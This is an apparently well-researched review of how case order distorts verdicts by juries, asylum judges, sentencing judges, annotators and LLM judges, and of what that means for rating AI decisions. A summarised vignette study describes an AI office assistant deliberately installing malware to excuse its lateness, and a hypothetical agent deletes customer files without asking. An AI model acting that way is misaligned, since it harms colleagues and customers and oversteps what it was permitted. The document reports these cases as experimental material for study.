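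On average, judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after a grant than after a denial. But many judges almost always granted or almost always refused claims from certain nationalities, so an earlier case could make little difference to their decisions. Without these judges, the effect was 1.1 points. It rose to 3.3 points when the two cases were also decided on the same day and were of the same legal type, meaning that both applicants had come forward themselves or that the authorities had caught both. Among these cases, the effect was roughly 6 points when both applicants had the same nationality, compared with 2 points when they did not.

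Chen and colleagues also estimate the share of decisions that would have gone the other way without this alternation. The share is 2 × b × a × (1 − a), where b is the size of the effect and a is the proportion of claims that judges grant. This formula gives 1.6% for the group with the 3.3-point effect and about 0.2%, or some 300 decisions, for the full sample. That share is small, but any of those applicants could have faced deportation to a country where they feared prison or death.

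Chen and colleagues attribute the alternation mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a short run of chance events should look balanced. People often think five coin flips are more likely to land heads, tails, heads, tails, heads than four heads followed by a tail, although the two sequences are equally likely. Likewise, a judge who has just heard two strong claims may expect the next one to be weak even before she opens the file. If the evidence is unclear, that expectation may influence her decision.

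Contrast would also make decisions alternate. The judge would start the next claim with no expectation about it, then find it weak compared with the last. The two explanations differ only in when the judge's opinion shifts, which court records don't show.

Judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after two grants in a row than after two denials. Compared with two denials, they were also 3.7 points less likely to grant a claim after a denial and then a grant, but there was no clear difference after a grant and then a denial. This ordering is indirect evidence of the gambler's fallacy, because a longer streak should create a stronger expectation that it will end, although the gap between 5.5 and 3.7 could be due to chance. The results also count against the idea that judges were keeping to a private quota, since a judge with a quota would care how many of the last two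 claims she had granted, not their order.

If contrast were responsible, the strength of the previous claim should matter as well as its outcome. A judge should find the next applicant less convincing after a very strong claim than after one that barely succeeded. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this once they had accounted for the previous decision. But they accept that they cannot rule out contrast, because their measures of a claim's strength were imperfect and a judge who has listened to an applicant for hours knows much that isn't in the data.

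The researchers also can't tell which asylum decisions were wrong, so they studied two other groups of professionals whose errors they could identify. In an experiment in India, loan officers reviewed six old loan applications in random order, and the researchers knew which loans had been repaid. Officers who earned the same for approving a bad loan as a good one were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had approved the one before. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the difference was 23 points. When the officers' pay depended on accuracy, the effect for the whole group was too small to distinguish from zero.

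The other group was baseball umpires, who must call a pitch a strike if it passes through a defined zone and the batter does not swing. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike just after calling one, even when the pitches were in the same place. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone. Because the zone is fixed, umpires have less room to compare one pitch with another, which makes the gambler's fallacy a more likely explanation than contrast. But asylum law has no comparable fixed boundary, so the umpires' calls are weak evidence about what the judges were doing.

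### Prison sentences after grave and mild cases

In the working paper *Judicial Scarring*, Srinivasan (2023) studies how judges sentence other defendants after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. He used 117,915 felony sentences that 56 judges imposed between 2011 and 2022 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. For each murder sentencing, he measured how that judge's sentences for other crimes changed and subtracted the change among judges in the same courthouse who had not sentenced a murderer around that time. This removes the effect of anything that changed sentences across the whole courthouse, such as a new policy on plea bargains.

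In the ten days after the murder sentencing, the judge's other sentences were 97 days longer, or 13% of the 756-day average. They averaged 37 days longer over the following 90 days, although the effect appeared to fade over about 40 days. Srinivasan counted probation and other alternatives to prison, which made up 44% of the sentences, as zero days. The increase could therefore reflect longer prison terms, more people going to prison, or both.

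The increase was larger for defendants who resembled the murderer. It was 186 days greater for defendants of the same race as the murderer than for others. It was also 211 days greater for people charged with serious felonies, though this result is less certain (p = 0.053), and the sentencing guidelines give judges more freedom in such cases. Because 76% of the convicted murderers were Black, Black defendants were affected more. Their increase was 131 days greater than that of other defendants, which is nearly as large as the usual gap of 142 days between Black defendants and others with similar charges.

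This pull toward the graver case matches the experiments in which judges gave a minor offender a longer sentence if they had first sentenced a killer. It is the opposite of the contrast effect that Pepitone and DiNubile found in a 1976 laboratory experiment. Srinivasan calls the effect only "anchoring-like" because a murder sentencing involves much more than a large number. The judge may have spent days on the details of a killing, and may end up angry or convinced that violent crime is more common than it is.

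The main weakness is that judges may have influenced the timing of the hearings. A judge who expects a murder sentencing to be a lot of work might postpone other difficult cases until it is over, and those cases would deserve longer sentences. Postponing them is harder because lawyers and judges normally agree on dates weeks or months ahead. Even so, the share of serious felonies among a judge's cases was about 2 percentage points higher in the ten days after a murder sentencing. Srinivasan controls for the class of felony, but two armed robberies in the same class can differ a great deal, and he acknowledges that such differences may have inflated his estimate.

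His margins of error may also be too narrow, because he calculated them as if every sentence were independent. Only 56 judges imposed the sentences, and the same sentence can appear in the comparison group for more than one murder.

The research behind *Relative judgments* found evidence for contrast in Pennsylvania. *Punishing on a Curve* (Leibovitch, 2017) explains the method. Pennsylvania courts assign cases to judges at random, so over time every judge in a district sees about the same mixture. In a new judge's first few months, however, chance can produce an unusually mild or unusually grave set of cases. Leibovitch paired newly elected judges who had started in the same district in the same year, one with milder cases and one with graver ones. She measured gravity with Pennsylvania's 1-to-14 score for each offence.

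After about three months, the two judges in a typical pair had seen cases that were about equally serious overall. Leibovitch compared their sentences only from then on, when both were getting similar cases. The judges who had begun with milder cases gave sentences that were two months longer on average, a 25% increase on the average sentence of eight months. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to sentence above the standard range in the state's guidelines. The difference took about six months to disappear.

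Parducci's range-frequency rule would predict this, since a burglary ranks as more serious among shoplifting cases than among armed robberies. But a new judge might also sensibly treat her first cases as a sample of ordinary crime and correct herself as she sees more, which would also produce a difference that fades within months. The study is therefore better evidence about new judges than about experienced ones.

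Leibovitch argues that the effect could last indefinitely in specialised courts, because a judge who hears only minor crimes or only juvenile cases never sees grave offences to compare them with. She cites several older studies that fit this idea. In California in the 1960s, for example, judges thought the prison terms they had to impose for marijuana offences were very harsh, and recommended release after the minimum of six to twelve months. The parole board was used to prisoners serving at least thirty months, and thought even eighteen months was too short. As Leibovitch says, observations like this cannot isolate a cause. Judges and parole boards differ in many ways besides their caseloads.

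### Leniency later in the sequence

Plonsky and colleagues found the drift toward leniency in some of the same courts, using records of 386,109 American asylum decisions and 20,796 Old Bailey verdicts. The drift persisted across breaks, so the researchers doubt that tiredness explains it. They propose instead that people want to avoid being caught in an inconsistency, and so come to favour whichever side is more likely to challenge them. For instance, an asylum judge might drift toward the applicants because those she refuses can appeal.

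This position effect is not universal. *Best to Be Last*, which analyses the same two sets of records, notes that an earlier study of parole hearings found the opposite. The shipwreck and organ donation experiments show no drift toward leniency either. One case in each pair got clearly lower ratings when it came second, and the change in the other case's ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

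Drift can also be mistaken for assimilation. If juries convict more often at the start of a session than at the end, neighbouring verdicts will tend to match, so it matters that Bindler and Hjalmarsson controlled for the stage of the session. Drift cannot explain the alternation in asylum judges' decisions, because it would make neighbouring decisions more alike.

The position result could again reflect changes in the cases themselves. If weaker prosecutions or stronger asylum claims tended to come late, decisions would grow more lenient even if jurors and judges applied the same standards throughout. Asylum courts take cases roughly in order of arrival, which makes this explanation less likely there.

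Experience does not consistently reduce these effects. Asylum judges with more than eight years on the bench alternated less between granting and denying asylum than newer judges did, but the drift toward leniency was stronger among experienced decision makers. At the Old Bailey, the previous verdict affected juries with experienced members as much as it affected other juries.

### Why the studies disagree

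| Study | Decision | What came before | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bindler and Hjalmarsson | Jury verdict | A conviction rather than an acquittal | Conviction about 4 to 9 points more likely | Assimilation |
| Chen and colleagues | Asylum ruling | A grant rather than a denial | Grant 0.5 to 3.3 points less likely | Contrast or gambler's fallacy |
| Srinivasan | Length of sentence | A murder sentencing in the last ten days | Sentence 97 days longer | Assimilation |
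| Leibovitch | Length of sentence | About three months of milder cases | Sentence two months longer | Contrast |
| Plonsky and colleagues | Jury verdicts and asylum rulings | More cases, of any kind | Decisions more lenient | Position effect |

The kind of decision alone cannot explain the pattern. Old Bailey juries and asylum judges both chose between two outcomes, yet their consecutive decisions were correlated in opposite directions. The two sentencing studies also had opposite results, although judges in both chose a number of days or months.

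For the sentencing studies, the amount of earlier experience may matter more. One recent murder is vivid and may lengthen the next few sentences while the judge still has it in mind. Months of mild or grave cases are more likely to change a judge's sense of what is normal. The same judge could therefore give longer sentences for a few weeks after a murder case, but shorter ones overall if she sees murders so often that other crimes look minor. Srinivasan's results bear only on the short-term effect, because he did not compare judges who sentence many murderers with judges who sentence few.

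Juries and single judges may differ because jurors have to agree. A juror who thinks an acquittal is due after five convictions must persuade eleven others, and saying so aloud would expose the weakness of the reason. Consistency is easier to defend in discussion ("we convicted the last man on less than this"). This might explain why the Old Bailey juries repeated their previous verdicts while asylum judges, deciding alone, alternated. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the contrast effect in the 1982 jury archives suggests that group decisions don't always lead to assimilation.

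Similarity strengthened the effect in three of the studies. Old Bailey verdicts were most closely linked when neighbouring cases were alike, asylum rulings alternated most when the applicants had the same nationality, and Cook County sentences rose most for defendants who resembled the murderer. But the effect ran in a different direction in the asylum courts, so similarity seems to affect how strongly one case influences the next more than the direction of that influence. This makes the shipwreck result a little less strange, because the asylum rulings also diverged most when the applicants were most similar.

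The quality of the evidence may also explain some of the disagreement. Hidden clustering could have created or enlarged the link between Old Bailey verdicts, and postponed cases could have lengthened the sentences in Cook County. Both biases would push the results toward assimilation. The asylum result is smaller, but the most likely forms of clustering would have hidden it rather than produced it. This makes alternation among asylum judges the more reliable of the two findings about successive decisions.

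### How the records differ from the shipwrecks

None of these studies compares cases as closely matched as Troop and Lagnado's two shipwrecks. Cases in court records are similar in a much looser sense, such as two thefts, two applicants from the same country or two defendants of the same race. Two thefts may differ in the value of the goods, the honesty of the witnesses and the defendant's reputation. Any of these differences could matter more to a jury than what the cases have in common.

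The mock jurors also knew exactly what had happened and disagreed only about blame. An asylum judge mostly has to decide whether to believe the applicant, and an Old Bailey jury often had to decide whether the defendant was the thief. The gambler's fallacy is a plausible explanation for order effects in decisions like these, since a judge might expect a liar after several honest applicants. It is a less plausible explanation for how the mock jurors judged the apprentice's killers, whose guilt did not depend on any uncertain fact.

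Court records also lack the baseline that the shipwreck experiments had, which was how people judged a case when it came first. Bindler and Hjalmarsson compare verdicts after a conviction with verdicts after an acquittal, and Chen and colleagues do the same with grants and denials. If an asylum judge is 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after granting the previous one than after denying it, we can't tell whether granting a claim makes her stricter or denying one makes her more generous.

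Finally, the previous decision in a court record reflects both the case and the judge's assessment of it. In the shipwreck experiments, everyone in the second-case group had read the same captain case, whether they convicted or acquitted. In the asylum data, a grant usually means both that the previous claim was strong and that the judge approved it, and the researchers could only partly separate the two.

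Asylum courts could still provide a closer match. People who fled the same attack on a village sometimes apply separately, with stories that are much the same except for one important difference, such as whether the applicant once fought for the other side. If the court happened to hear the more sympathetic applicant first in some pairs and second in others, researchers could compare how the less sympathetic applicant fared in each order. They would need hundreds of such pairs, and someone would have to read the files to find them.

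## Do order effects distort people's ratings of what AI systems decide?

Order effects probably distort these ratings, but no published experiment seems to have tested this directly, either by varying the order of cases when people judge AI decisions or by comparing judging an AI and a human in sequence with judging each alone. The best available evidence comes from people who score translations or label texts in long queues, where earlier items shift later scores, usually by a small amount. Using AI judges doesn't remove the problem, because their decisions also depend on the ones they have just made.

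### Who rates AI decisions, and why

AI developers pay annotators to score what their models produce, often dozens of items in one sitting. Developers use human feedback to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024, *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*), so a distorted rating can affect how a model behaves as well as how it scores. Researchers also check automatic judges against human preferences (Li and Ding, 2026, *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*), so a distortion in the human ratings can become part of the standard for judging them.

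Other reviewers grade AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. This work can be much like the mock jurors' task. Suppose one agent deletes a customer's old files after asking permission, and another deletes them without asking. A reviewer who reads about the careful agent first has just seen that the other one could have asked.

Researchers also ask ordinary people whether a machine's moral choices are acceptable. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes an experiment in which each participant evaluated ten pairs of answers to ethical questions. Each pair had one answer from a person and one from the language model GPT-4. For *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), researchers collected judgements of 60 ethical scenarios from people and from older GPT models. A new group then said whether they agreed with the judgements and guessed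 whether a human or an AI had made them.

Ratings like these matter most when there is no other way to check a decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, note that a prediction that someone will reoffend can be compared with what the person later does. There is no comparable test of whether a legal opinion is correct or an award of damages is appropriate. When an AI system produces either one, evaluators usually have to rely on the views of people who may have just read another opinion or award.

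### When one AI's bad behaviour affects opinions of others

The closest evidence is indirect and concerns reputation. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, described to half of them as a chatbot and to the rest as a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues got into trouble for poor work. In the other, it followed the normal procedure for installing software and nothing went wrong.

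Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave well or badly in various situations, and how likely chatbots or human assistants in general were to do so. After the sabotage, they thought worse of the individual assistant and of the whole group. The effect on ratings of the group was about as large for human assistants as for chatbots.

In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The sabotage still damaged people's opinion of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it no longer damaged their opinion of humans when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. They also describe a similar result by Longoni and colleagues, who ran 13 experiments, with over 3,000 participants, about government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's expectations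 of other AIs more than a human's mistake lowered their expectations of other humans.

This looks like assimilation, and it suggests that an AI's decision might seem worse after another AI has behaved badly. But the participants rated AIs as a group, not a particular decision by a second AI. Schwarz and Bless's theory gives a reason to expect different results from the two tasks. People should include a chatbot that sabotages its colleagues in their idea of chatbots in general, which should lower their opinion of the group. When they judge one decision by a different chatbot, they could instead compare that chatbot with the saboteur, which would make it look better.

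Experiments on machines in moral dilemmas leave a similar gap. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports one in which participants found it less permissible for an AI than for a human to act in the trolley dilemma, and blamed the AI more, but judged the two alike in the footbridge dilemma. In research on human agents, ratings of the trolley dilemma shift most with order, so the difference between the AI and the human might grow or shrink if people judged the footbridge dilemma first.

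### Sequence effects in annotation

There is much better evidence about annotators, although most of it concerns simpler judgements than whether a decision was right. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed several collections of labels from paid online workers. Their equation resembles the one that economists use for court decisions:

current label = b₀ + b₁ × previous label + b₂ × correct label + error

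The correct label usually came from an expert. If b₁ is not zero after the equation accounts for that label, the order of the items has caused workers to make mistakes. Researchers who study courts rarely have anything like a correct label.

In two of the tasks, workers chose between two answers and tended to alternate. In one, they decided which of two events happened first. Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, the odds of giving one of the answers were about 43% lower if they had just given it. In the other task, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, the odds were about 16% lower. Contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain this.

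The opposite happened when workers scored machine translations. They worked through 100 sentences at a time, using a 100-point slider to rate how well each translation captured the meaning of a human one. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a low-scoring translation than after a high-scoring one. This effect, called assimilation, is the most relevant result here because the workers were rating a machine's output.

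The size of the effect is uncertain. The gap of 0.18 is not adjusted for the quality of the translations, so some of it may reflect good translations that clustered together by chance. The equation adjusts for quality, and for reliable workers its b₁ of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07. But Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average of many workers' scores to measure quality. Those workers had all seen the sentences in the same order, so their average contained some of the same bias, which probably makes 0.07 too low.

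Adding workers also did not remove the gap, because they all saw the translations in the same order and could all underrate one that followed a terrible translation. When Mathur and colleagues averaged the scores of 15 workers, the gap fell only to 0.12.

The order effect weakened a little with practice. Among reliable workers, b₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the slider. Reliable workers showed no clear effect in another task, where they rated the emotions in news headlines. They rated each headline for several emotions in turn, so they made six other ratings between one anger score and the next.

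Beck and colleagues studied how labels change over a longer sequence. They had 908 people in the United States read tweets in batches of 50 and say whether each contained hate speech or offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language.

This is a position effect, and Beck and colleagues think boredom or fatigue may explain it. But all 15 people who labelled a given batch saw its tweets in the same order, so the later tweets could have been milder by chance. The researchers accept that a randomization failure might have produced the decline. They also cannot tell whether individual tweets caused contrast or assimilation.

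The order of two questions about the same tweet can affect its ratings more than the tweet's place in the queue. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. Perhaps people who had already called a tweet offensive felt less need to label it hate speech too.

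There is little newer evidence about human annotators. For the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. One annotator noticed becoming more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and giving the next texts lower scores. This clearly describes a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression and concerns ordinary texts, so the best figures on how people rate machine output still come from translations made in 2013.

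It is hard to know how far these findings apply to ratings of AI decisions. Someone scoring a translation can compare it with a correct version, which should limit the influence of the previous item, but someone judging whether a self-driving car was right to swerve has no correct answer to check against. In the baseball study, the previous call affected umpires more when a pitch was close to the edge of the strike zone, so the effects might be larger in moral cases that divide opinion.

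### How order could reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, evaluators compare two AI systems, A and B, by asking people to rate how reasonable each system's decision was on a scale from 0 to 100. System A's decision would score 60 if people judged it first, and system B's would score 52 if they judged that one first.

Now suppose people see a more sympathetic case just before they judge A's decision. If the decision's score falls by 15 points, as the apprentice case's did in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, A gets 45. B still gets 52 because people judged its decision first. The evaluators conclude that B is better, although neither system's decision has changed.

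This assumes that A's decision is labile, like the apprentice case, and that people react to an AI's decision as they would to a sailor's, which they may not. *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* suggests that people might read a motive into a human manager's moral verdict but see the same verdict from an AI as the impersonal application of a rule. That explanation is tentative, but if it is right, a comparison that makes a person look callous might have less effect on how people see an AI.

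The size of the fall is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for the shipwreck result ran from about 7 to 24 points. A fall of 7 points would leave A at 53, still just ahead of B.

The result also depends on how people encounter B's decision. Much of the 15-point fall may have come from a general tendency to judge the second case more harshly. A rough split of the shipwreck data suggests that this tendency accounts for 10 points and contrast with the earlier case for the other 5. The table shows what would happen in several arrangements if that split is right.

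| What people judged beforehand | Score for A | Score for B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing before either decision | 60 | 52 | A, by 8 |
| A sympathetic case before A, nothing before B | 45 | 52 | B, by 7 |
| A sympathetic case before A for half of A's raters, nothing before B | 52.5 | 52 | A, by 0.5 |
| A sympathetic case before A, an unrelated case before B | 45 | 42 | A, by 3 |
| A sympathetic case before A, an appalling case before B | 45 | 47 | B, by 2 |

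When people judge both decisions second, the general harshness cancels out, so only contrast can reverse the ranking, and it does so only when it lowers A's score and raises B's. An evaluation is more vulnerable to a reversal when everyone judges the same system first, because the harshness then lowers only the other system's scores.

Order effects are much less likely to distort a comparison between systems in a large evaluation with a random order. If each system has hundreds of decisions in the queue, its decisions will follow about as many sympathetic cases as the other's. For this reason, Mathur and colleagues did not expect sequence effects to change the overall rankings of translation systems in their data, although the scores of individual translations remained biased. They also noticed that someone who controlled the order could cheat by always placing a rival's translations after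 bad ones. If ratings of AI decisions show contrast, that person would have to place the rival's decisions after good ones instead.

People's moral rankings sometimes reverse when only the evaluation procedure changes. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies, with 719 participants, on sacrificing one person to save others. When people evaluated the cases separately, they rated killing someone directly to save many as worse than killing someone indirectly to save a few. When they evaluated the two together, they gave the opposite ranking. The studies involved human actions rather than AI decisions, and they didn't show a case order effect, because the people who compared the actions saw both at once. But the result makes a reversal in ratings of AI decisions more plausible.

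### AI judges also depend on order

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because models can score far more material than people can. When a model scores several items in one session, its earlier answers are part of the text it works from, so they can influence the next answer. This can happen even though a model doesn't get tired or bored and presumably doesn't worry about looking inconsistent.

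Li and Ding tested for order effects in three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model read the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders and accepted or rejected them one by one, making 6,000 decisions. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those just after an acceptance, a difference of 6.4 percentage points (confidence interval 3.9 to 8.9). The other two models showed similar patterns.

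Some of that difference may arise because each session contained every proposal exactly once. After Gemini accepted a good proposal, the remaining ones were slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this could produce a gap of up to 3.4 points even if the model judged each one independently. However, Gemini was stricter in some sessions than in others, which makes neighbouring decisions more alike and would hide some of the alternation.

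Li and Ding dealt with both problems by fitting an equation to the decisions:

log-odds of acceptance = quality of the proposal + β × previous decision + first-place effect + leniency in that session

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds. The previous decision is coded as 1 if it was an acceptance and 0 if it was a rejection, so a negative β means that decisions tend to alternate. For Gemini, β was −0.53, so the odds of acceptance were about 41% lower after an acceptance than after a rejection. For Claude, β was −1.06, and the odds were about 65% lower. Claude's decisions also depended on the two decisions before the previous one, though less strongly.

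Li and Ding tested the equation against 100 new sessions. They measured how often each kind of decision followed another, up to three places later, and 34 of the 36 figures fell within the predicted ranges. The equation therefore describes the sequences well, but it doesn't explain why they alternate. The models may have compared each proposal with the last, or they may have learned from human writing that a run of acceptances should soon end.

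In a simulation based on the fitted equation, with six proposals of roughly equal quality, Claude accepted the first proposal in the queue 91% of the time and the second only 42% of the time. After that, its acceptance rate settled at just over 50%. Gemini's rate was between 66% and 70% in all six positions. The first-position judgement would therefore be a very generous baseline for a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5.

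All three are small, cheap models, so larger ones might do better. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, by Toscane Bessis and colleagues, provides some evidence of improvement. In their experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read English versions of the Polish criminal files that Wojciechowski and colleagues had given to judges and lawyers. Reversing the order of the evidence changed both models' ratings of guilt, but it changed those of GPT-5.2, the newer model, less. Instructions to think like a legal expert or deliberate carefully did not reliably remove the effect. Each trial contained only one case, so the experiment did not test how one case affects the next.

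### Averages can mislead

The usual response to order effects in AI judges is to shuffle the items many times and average the results. Li and Ding show that this works for finding the best item in a set if that item is far enough ahead of the next best. It can fail when comparing two groups of items, such as the outputs of two AI systems.

The difficulty comes from turning quality into a percentage. Suppose system B produces two answers, each with a quality of 1 on the log-odds scale, so a judge accepts each 73% of the time. System A produces one answer with a quality of 3 and another with a quality of −1. The judge accepts the first 95% of the time and the second 27% of the time, an average of 61%. System A looks 12 points worse, although both systems have an average quality of 1.

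In one of Li and Ding's simulations, two groups had the same average quality, but quality varied much more in one of them. A standard test on the averages wrongly showed a difference more often as data increased, from 18% of trials with 30 sessions to 55% with 150.

Whether it is wrong depends on what the evaluators want to know. If they care about how often a system's answers are acceptable, the difference between 61% and 73% is real, and system A is worse. This gap would exist even if order didn't affect the judge. So the problem is partly about what an average means, and order effects add to it by changing how readily the judge accepts each item.

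### What agreement between human and AI judges can show

Developers often defend an AI judge by showing that it agrees with people, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if order affects both the AI's ratings and the people's. In the hypothetical comparison of systems A and B, a human panel and an AI judge might both see the sympathetic case just before A's decision. If both then marked A down by 15 points, they would agree that B was better, even though both would have ranked A higher if they had judged each decision with no other case before it.

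Order can also hide agreement between evaluators. Suppose a person and an AI have the same opinion of every decision in a long list. The quality of the decisions varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, order shifts each score with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each judge makes unrelated random errors of the same size. The table shows how closely their scores would match. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

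| How the two judges meet the decisions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same order, and order shifts their scores in the same direction | 0.83 |
| Separate random orders | 0.67 |
| Same order, but order shifts their scores in opposite directions | 0.50 |

The last row describes a real possibility, since the translation workers' scores moved toward the previous score while the three AI judges' decisions tended to alternate. But the workers used a slider while the AI judges chose between two answers, and people given two answers also tended to alternate. Li and Ding did not ask people to judge the same 30 proposals, so their experiment cannot show whether human reviewers would have reacted to the order in the same way.

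Li and Ding did compare the AI judges with a human verdict in another test. Two statistical methods had each picked pairs of words that seemed to belong together in statistics papers, such as "false" and "discovery". The three models judged whether 30 of these pairs were meaningful, with the pairs shown in 160 random orders. In the simple averages, GPT-5.4-mini's judgments favored the newer method's pairs, Claude's showed no clear difference, and Gemini's favored the older method's pairs. After Li and Ding fitted their equation, GPT-5.4-mini's and Claude's judgments favored the newer method, and Gemini's showed no clear difference.

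The human evaluation had also favoured the newer method, and Li and Ding treat this as the correct answer. But that evaluation comes from the 2020 paper that introduced the method, and Li co-wrote that paper. Although the evaluators may well have been right about the words, they were not a neutral standard, so an AI judge's agreement with them is limited evidence that it is accurate.

An AI judge can also be very consistent but biased. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* found that language models made more consistent legal decisions than people but had some similar biases, for instance in cases with several accusations. If the human ratings contain the same bias, comparing them with the AI's decisions will not reveal it.

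Agreement between human and AI raters is more informative when they have seen the decisions in separate random orders. Their matching scores then can't be explained by a reaction to the same neighbouring case, so they are probably responding to something in the decisions themselves. They could still both be responding to the wrong thing, such as how confidently an AI system explains what it did.

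## Is the second verdict a mistake, and how can an evaluation guard against order?

Whether the second verdict is a mistake depends on why it changed. It is a mistake if a juror is harsher on the apprentice's killers only because she judges them second, but if she learned something relevant from the captain case, her verdict may be better than it would otherwise have been. We cannot tell from the shipwreck experiments which of these happened. An evaluator who wants to know what people think of a single case can avoid order effects by giving each person only one case or by using only each person's first judgement, but not by shuffling the order.

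### Same facts, different verdicts

The apprentice's killers did the same thing whichever story a juror reads first. If the law is also the same, it is hard to see why the verdict should change. Across the two shipwreck experiments, about 16 more jurors in every 100 convicted when they had already judged the captain case. A defendant could fairly complain that another crew's trial had nothing to do with his case.

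In some jobs, judgements have a right answer, and order effects cause people to get it wrong. Baseball umpires' calls depend partly on their previous call, although the strike zone has not moved. Nobody can check a murder verdict against a known right answer, but the umpires' errors show that a previous case can shift professionals' judgements even when it contains no information about the current one.

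In law, precedent can make such an accident last. Courts often follow an earlier ruling even when they would have decided the case differently, because litigants need to know where they stand. Troop and Lagnado point out that the first decision on a new question, and anything arbitrary that affected it, can therefore have a large influence on the law. The problem should be worst when a higher court makes the ruling, because lower courts must follow it, while courts at the same level can consider it but don't have to follow it.

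Jury verdicts do not set precedents, so this worry applies to the organ donation cases rather than the shipwrecks. In the organ donation cases, most participants who considered the multiple sclerosis patient's application first granted it, while most who considered it second refused it. If real judges reacted the same way, the legality of such donations in England might depend on which patient happened to apply first.

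Troop and Lagnado suggest that courts could follow precedent less strictly when there are few earlier rulings on a question. Later judges could then correct early rulings skewed by the order in which cases happened to arrive, but litigants would lose some of the predictability that precedent provides. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on why the order effect occurs, and Troop and Lagnado accept that nobody yet knows.

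The leading English case on killing at sea was much like the apprentice case, since Dudley and Stephens drew no lots and killed the weakest person aboard. Nobody can know whether the law would be different if the first crew to reach the court had killed a willing captain, but Coleridge's dismissive remark about choosing a victim by ballot suggests it would not be.

### What a juror could learn from an earlier case

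Some philosophers have argued that moral intuitions are unreliable because they depend on the order of the cases. In reply, *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of result. In an "updating effect", people answer after each case, so an earlier case can inform a later answer. In a "genuine ordering effect", people answer only after they have seen all the cases, and the order still makes a difference.

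By this definition, the shipwreck and organ donation experiments found updating effects, as did most of the trolley experiments. Horne and Livengood argue that an updating effect alone gives us no reason to distrust a judgement, since someone who changes her mind after hearing more may have learned something. They do not claim that updating makes a judgement reliable.

A genuine ordering effect is more troubling, because people reach different judgements from the same information when they see it in a different order. But Horne and Livengood think the evidence for such effects in philosophical cases is weak. They add that a rule against trusting any judgement sensitive to order would also discredit memory, perception, testimony and careful reasoning. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, but we do not conclude that memory is worthless.

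The defence in the apprentice case depended partly on how a reasonable person would have acted, so a juror could properly change her verdict after realising she had overlooked the option of a lottery. The example of the captain's crew can remind her that the defendants had this option, although the crew is fictional and so is not evidence of how starving sailors behave.

If people are harsher on whatever they judge second, learning from the first case cannot justify the whole change. By the rough split of the shipwreck data, at most 5 points of the fall would then be due to anything people learned from the captain case. That split depends on assumptions that may be wrong, but anyone who argues for trusting the second verdict has to address the possibility that people judge the second case more harshly whatever it is.

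### Judging alone and judging together

Legal scholars have had a similar dispute about whether people judge better when they see one case or several. It began with an experiment on punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, recruited 1,035 jury-eligible people in Travis County, Texas. In every case, a large company already owed $500,000 in compensation, and participants decided how severely to punish it.

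Some cases involved physical injury, as when a child was hospitalized after a childproof safety cap failed. Others involved financial harm, as when a company sold repainted cars as new. Each participant judged one case on its own and then read a case of the other kind. They said whether the new defendant deserved more, less or the same punishment, and then judged that case too. Two thirds of participants answered in dollars and the rest on a scale from 0 to 8.

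Averaged across three injury cases, the median award was $1 million when people judged each case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly. Ratings on the 0–8 scale followed the same pattern, so the difficulty of choosing a dollar figure cannot fully explain the result.

Sunstein and colleagues think people judge a case against others of the same kind. We call an eagle large and a cabin small, although the cabin is much bigger, because we compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. A juror who considers a child's injury alone compares it with other injuries. She may not think about how much worse injuries usually are than financial losses until she has to compare the two.

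This means that a first-position judgement is not free of comparison. The evaluator has not supplied another case, so the juror supplies her own.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of comparing from the effect of order, because the case that people compared was also the one they judged second. A general tendency to punish more the second time would not explain the result by itself, since it should have raised the financial awards too. But, as with the shipwrecks, that tendency could produce the same pattern if one case also influenced how people judged the other.

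Sunstein and colleagues regard the comparison as an improvement. They propose testing for coherence by checking whether two judgements that seemed sensible separately still seem sensible together. In their view, punishments that fail this test are unjust, because people would reject the overall pattern if they could see it. They also acknowledge that people may have no consistent moral preferences for comparing cases to reveal.

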